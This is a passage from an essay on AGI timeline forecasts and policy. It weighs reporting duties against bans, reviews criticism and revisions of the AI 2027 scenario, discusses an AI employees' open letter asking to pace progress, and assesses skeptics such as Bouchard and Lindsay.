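A reporting duty generally needs less evidence than a ban because it costs less and is easier to repeal. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting duty costs $10 million and would prevent 1% of the loss on average, while a ban costs $10 billion and would prevent half of it. With these invented figures, the duty is worth its cost once the chance of disaster reaches 1%, but the ban is not until the chance reaches 20%.

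Supporters of a ban have to show both that the danger is real and that a ban would work. One commenter on Bouchard's December post noted that even a pause passed by an elected legislature could do harm if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical researchers.

Reporting duties have drawbacks too. Lindsay points out that the companies that would profit from AGI are also calling for safety rules, which would benefit them by making it harder for newcomers to compete. A government can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers. Reports also accomplish little unless somebody reads them and can act on them. Before requiring one, officials should be able to name a result that would change what they do.

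### *AI 2027* and its critics

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several others published *AI 2027*, which they called their best guess at the effects of superhuman AI over the following five years. As *My response to AI 2027* (2025) summarizes it, people build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 either there is a utopia, at least for Americans, or everyone is dead. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, millions of people, including the US vice president, have read, watched or heard the forecast.

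Critics object partly to that reach. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the best AI forecasts have done much more to attract discussion than to reduce ignorance, and have spread confidence the evidence doesn't justify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, regards the AI 2027 scenario as fiction rather than science, though he thinks its authors are worth listening to. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he argues that it persuades more through storytelling than through forecasting, and that spreading fear may harm the cause of AI safety, which he supports. Other critics add that most readers saw the scenario before anyone outside the team had examined the model behind it, and will never see the corrections.

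The criticism of the presentation is largely fair. The title gives one year without showing the range of dates behind it, and the story's two endings leave out the less dramatic possibility that AI takes longer to reach this level. Kokotajlo's more recent median forecast for AI that matches top experts is 2030, which implies about an even chance that such AI won't exist by the end of that year and neither ending will have happened.

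AI 2027 does much better on definitions and revision. Its authors have published probabilities and defined their milestones in ways that others can check. For example, an "automated coder" exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. When they graded the scenario in early 2026, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. At that rate, something they expected within two years would take about three.

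Bouchard compares their later dates to Musk's postponements, writing that "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029," and adds that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus slipped from 2030 to 2033 within a year. But in the spring of 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months. It cited, among other reasons, a new version of METR's measurements and data on newer models, and it tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Someone who was only protecting a failed prediction would have little reason to move the date earlier again, since that makes it easier to prove wrong.

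Defenders of *AI 2027* say that its policy concerns are the same whether the right date is 2026 or 2033. That is true of work that takes many years, which has to start now either way. But an emergency measure that makes sense only if superhuman AI is a year or two away has to be justified by a well-supported probability of that timing, not by an exciting story.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

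Clark reports in his newsletter that in July 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies, some of them senior, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States to help them pace AI progress.

The letter is more credible than a chief executive's prediction of AGI because its signatories are employees asking the government to slow their own company down, which could reduce the value of their shares. They also see systems that outsiders don't. The AI Now Institute might reply that the letter is still advertising, and big companies could gain if the rules held back their smaller rivals. Neither objection explains very well why employees would ask for limits on their own work. Still, people who worry about AI were probably more likely to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

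Whether the request is proportionate depends on what "pace" means. A government could require companies to report how fast their models are improving, which would cost little and be useful even if AGI is distant. It could prepare a way to limit large training runs without using it yet, so that it could act quickly later. Or it could order an immediate halt, which would need much stronger evidence and an agreed way to end it. It would be wrong to call everyone who signed an alarmist because some people want a halt.

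President Trump's worry that slowing AI development would help China is reasonable, but it needs evidence as much as any warning does. That evidence should address how far ahead the United States is, how much of its lead it would lose, and whether China would slow down too. Anyone who relies on this argument also has to be consistent about what AI can do, because losing the race to build AGI wouldn't matter much if AGI were a fantasy.

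Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* opposes an international treaty to ban superintelligence, though it accepts that advanced AI needs a thoughtful regulatory framework. It notes that runaway machines are a familiar theme of science fiction. This may explain why people find the idea easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since novelists also wrote about trips to the moon before anyone went there.

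The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that superintelligence is coming. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models. Slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore affect only one branch of AI research. If he is right, a slowdown would do less damage than its opponents fear, so it would take less evidence to justify one.

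### A chance of less than 1 in 5,000

Bouchard is more careful than many people who dismiss AGI. In the November 2025 post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard gives a probability, specifies what AGI would have to do, and makes claims that others can check. One of the best arguments in the post compares how fast people and machines learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even on very generous assumptions, a professional player needs only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

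The post originally put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Three weeks later, Bouchard added a footnote lowering it to significantly less than 1 in 5,000, even though the new estimate covers two more years, through the end of 2034. The footnote gives no reason for the change.

Elsewhere the post is much less certain. Bouchard argues that AI models will need to learn from video before they can become AGI, and writes that "we have no idea when it will be solved". As in the exchange with Byrnes, not knowing when a problem will be solved can't justify such a confident forecast. Bouchard finds the same fault in *AI 2027*, in the opposite direction.

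According to the post, a correct new idea from a language model could change a reader's mind. If GPT-5.6 Sol really solved the cycle double cover conjecture, that sign has appeared, and the estimated chance of AGI by 2034 should rise. But even if the result were ten times as likely with AGI on the way by then as without it, the estimate would rise only from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500. In October 2026 Bouchard was still criticizing the other side, in a post called *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*.

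Bouchard also predicted that the value of AI companies would crash, and thought this should count as evidence against near-term AGI. It would be some evidence, since investors would have found that AI earned less than they hoped. But internet use kept growing after the shares of internet companies crashed in 2000.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", and argues that a machine without a body or moral commitments can't have human judgment. That may be true, but he doesn't name anything an AI system could do that would show he was wrong. His practical advice is much better than his forecast. He wants armed forces to study how people misuse and over-trust the AI they already have, which would be worth doing no matter when AGI arrives.
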